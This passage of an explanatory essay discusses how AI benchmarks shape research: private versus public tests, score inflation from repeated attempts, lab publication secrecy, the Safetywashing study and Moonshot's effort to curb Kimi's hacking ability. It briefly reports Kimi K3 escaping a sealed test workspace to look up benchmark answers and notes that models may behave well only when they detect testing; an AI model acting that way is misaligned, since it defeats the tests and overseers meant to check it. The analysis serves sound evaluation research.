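| Disclose funders and their access | A hidden advantage | Some funders may refuse to pay |

Keeping tasks private gives limited protection. Unless a company hands over its model, a tester has to send the tasks to the company's computers and trust it not to keep them. Withholding the answers also does little to stop a company that can pay experts to answer the questions. It does prevent models from looking up the answers, and such lookups are a real problem. In August 2026, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 escaped from a test's sealed-off workspace to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

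Keeping a test small is more promising, because measuring an ability takes far fewer tasks than training it. If a model solves half of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, so its true success rate is probably between 40% and 60%. That is precise enough to detect a jump from 15% to 60%, but not to rank two models whose scores are three points apart. DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions for training, so a hundred would be of little use. MATH and GSM8K each came with 7,500 training problems, and their makers could have measured progress without publishing them.

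However, a small test is easier to exploit through repeated attempts. By the √(i/N) rule, a developer who has seen four scores on a 100-task test could in the worst case raise its score by about 20 percentage points without improving the model. The tester should therefore run the test itself and limit how often it reports a score.

Delaying the publication of capability charts is a poor choice. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a chart published six months late understates the newest models' horizons by a factor of about three (2^(6/3.6) = 3.2). Developers would lose little because they can run their own tests.

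Disclosing who paid for a test and who can see its tasks lets contributors refuse to take part, a choice that many of FrontierMath's mathematicians never had. It doesn't stop a funder from using the tasks. For dangerous abilities, the best arrangement is probably a small private test like AISI's, with a few outside reviewers to check the tasks for errors.

### METR's presentation choices

Thomas Kwa of METR has listed several choices that reduce the pressure on companies to compete. METR publishes no leaderboard and doesn't color the models on its chart by company, which makes it harder to see at a glance which company is ahead. The time-horizon paper discusses risks, and METR has added caveats and follow-up studies. METR also keeps many tasks private, though Kwa says this is largely to keep the results valid.

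These choices are easy for METR to make but probably have little effect. Anyone can sort the published numbers by company in a minute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly competed over their scores anyway.

METR could further limit how much it helps developers by publishing less often, seeking less publicity or even making a worse benchmark. Kwa found none of these options appealing, though he thought they might become so. He argued that companies already believe AI could soon improve itself and are openly working toward that, while the public doesn't believe it. If he is right, the public would lose more than developers would from less frequent or less publicized results.

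### When companies withhold their methods

Some developers also limit what they publish about making AI more capable. In March 2023, *Core views on AI safety* explained that Anthropic generally doesn't publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it immediately.

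The policy leaves a large gray area. Anthropic publishes research on making models helpful and honest, including training on human feedback. It counts this as safety research but acknowledges that the work also has economic value. A rival could use the same methods to build a better product.

Google DeepMind has reportedly restricted the publication of its research for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the company had made publishing harder to protect its lead, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to text quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the papers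 that introduced the transformer now.

A six-month embargo could matter for a paper like DeepMind's 2022 one on scaling laws. If a rival would have found the better split of compute between model size and training text on its own within 6 to 12 months, immediate publication saved it up to a year. The embargo would have reduced that to six months at most.

### Does secrecy slow everyone down?

A company that keeps a method secret still uses it, so secrecy slows the most advanced models only when leading companies would have learned something from each other. Suppose two companies each discover a different way to halve the compute they need. Sharing would let both train a given model with a quarter of the compute instead of half, a difference that fivefold annual growth in compute would make up in about five months. If both discovered the same method, secrecy wouldn't delay either of them.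 Researchers also change employers and take ideas with them, so the delay would often be shorter.

Withholding results hurts universities and smaller companies more than the leading companies, because the smaller groups can't afford to repeat the experiments. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues regard a wider gap between the leaders and the rest as an advantage if the leaders are cautious, since the leaders would have more time for safety work. They expect restrictions on publishing to have only a small effect on when very powerful AI arrives. They propose a private repository that records the date of each finding, so that researchers can keep a finding private without losing credit for it. They also point out that a company can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back one it has published.

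Their argument depends on the leaders deserving that trust, and secrecy makes it harder to find out whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outsiders know particularly little about models companies use only internally, though it recognizes that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. If the first group is right, public benchmarks will increasingly measure models weaker than the best ones.

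Outside evaluators could fill that gap, but Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding information to slow AI down or to stay ahead.

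Most AI startups publish very little research. John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford examined 317 AI startups valued at more than $1 billion and found that over half had never led a scientific paper or preprint (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study overstates how secretive companies are, because it didn't count the blog posts and technical reports where they now announce much of their work. AI has advanced very quickly even though so many companies published so little, which suggests that withholding one more paper wouldn't slow it much.

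### Could benchmarks steer research toward safety?

If benchmarks attract effort to whatever they measure, researchers could build them for safety properties, such as honesty or resistance to misuse. A developer that tried to top the leaderboard would then make its model safer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has proposed judging safety research by how little it advances general capabilities. His own MATH benchmark, which measures mathematical problem solving, would fail that test. So would a method that makes a model more honest only by making it more knowledgeable, because developers would have sought that improvement anyway.

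In *Safetywashing*, Ren et al. (2024) checked how far existing safety benchmarks differ from capability benchmarks. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, and put the scores on the same scale. They then chose weights for the benchmarks so that the weighted sum of scores varied as much as possible among the models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores, so they used it as each model's capability score.

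Next, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means greater safety. They gave the correlation as a percentage, which is negative if more capable models tend to score worse.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 82.2% |
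| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

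The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first four tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability, which lets a company advertise a larger model as a safer one, a practice they call safetywashing.

Small choices in scoring can cause the problem. One common measure of whether a model knows how sure to be is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of

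(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always states 85% is less well calibrated, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second term rewards accuracy, and across the chat models the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. Using only the first term, which measures calibration error, removes most of that effect.

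The study doesn't show that safety benchmarks speed up AI. A high correlation means that more capable models score better, not that working on the benchmark makes them more capable. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test scored by coin flips would have a correlation near zero.

However, there is some evidence that a safety test can become an ordinary capability test. GPQA's makers designed it for experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) used it as one of two measures of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues also found that developers ignore instructions about how to use a test. For example, Google DeepMind reported one set of bias questions as a safety measure, although its makers had included the set only for comparison.

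### Safety is a harder target

Later studies found a different obstacle, which is that safety benchmarks can disagree about which systems are safer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that they ranked models in similar orders when they were meant to test the same capability, but not when they were meant to test the same safety property. The benchmarks may still be good, because a property like fairness may have several unrelated parts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that the choice of benchmark could reverse which agents looked safer.

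*Safety, or Just Capability?* tested whether agent-safety benchmarks predict the behavior of about 20 models in other settings. One benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, which is nearly the same property, but only 0.13 with a separate measure of misaligned behavior.

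The common task framework worked in speech recognition partly because researchers agreed on what counted as a correct word. Safety researchers have no such agreement for most properties, so a company could top one safety leaderboard without improving on another. Benchmarks will probably be best at steering research toward safety when the goal is narrow and easy to check, such as refusing to help with a specific kind of attack. Even then, a model might learn to behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

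### A test used to confirm a reduction

People can use a test of a dangerous ability such as hacking to raise that ability in a model, but a cautious developer can also use it to check that the ability has fallen. Moonshot ran this kind of check before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Because the model is open-weight, Moonshot could not rely on safeguards that run on its own computers. The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

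*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training text and security tasks in the trial-and-error training, and removed both but kept general programming tasks. It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

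The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the 57-point rise since K3. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can run the downloaded model more than three times per flaw, or train it on hacking material again.

This fits AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes with better programming. A developer that wants to keep the programming skill may not be able to remove much more of the hacking skill by deleting data. The result is useful to other developers that want to limit misuse, and nobody else can train on the tasks because Moonshot kept its test in-house.

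AISI has since run its own tests of the released model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and was no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so Moonshot seems to have kept its promise not to extend the frontier. But no open-weight model had reached that level before, so the reduction looks small next to the capability that remained. Only Moonshot has the version trained with the security material, so outsiders can't check the 9.5-point difference. Moonshot could let AISI test both versions privately without releasing the more dangerous one.
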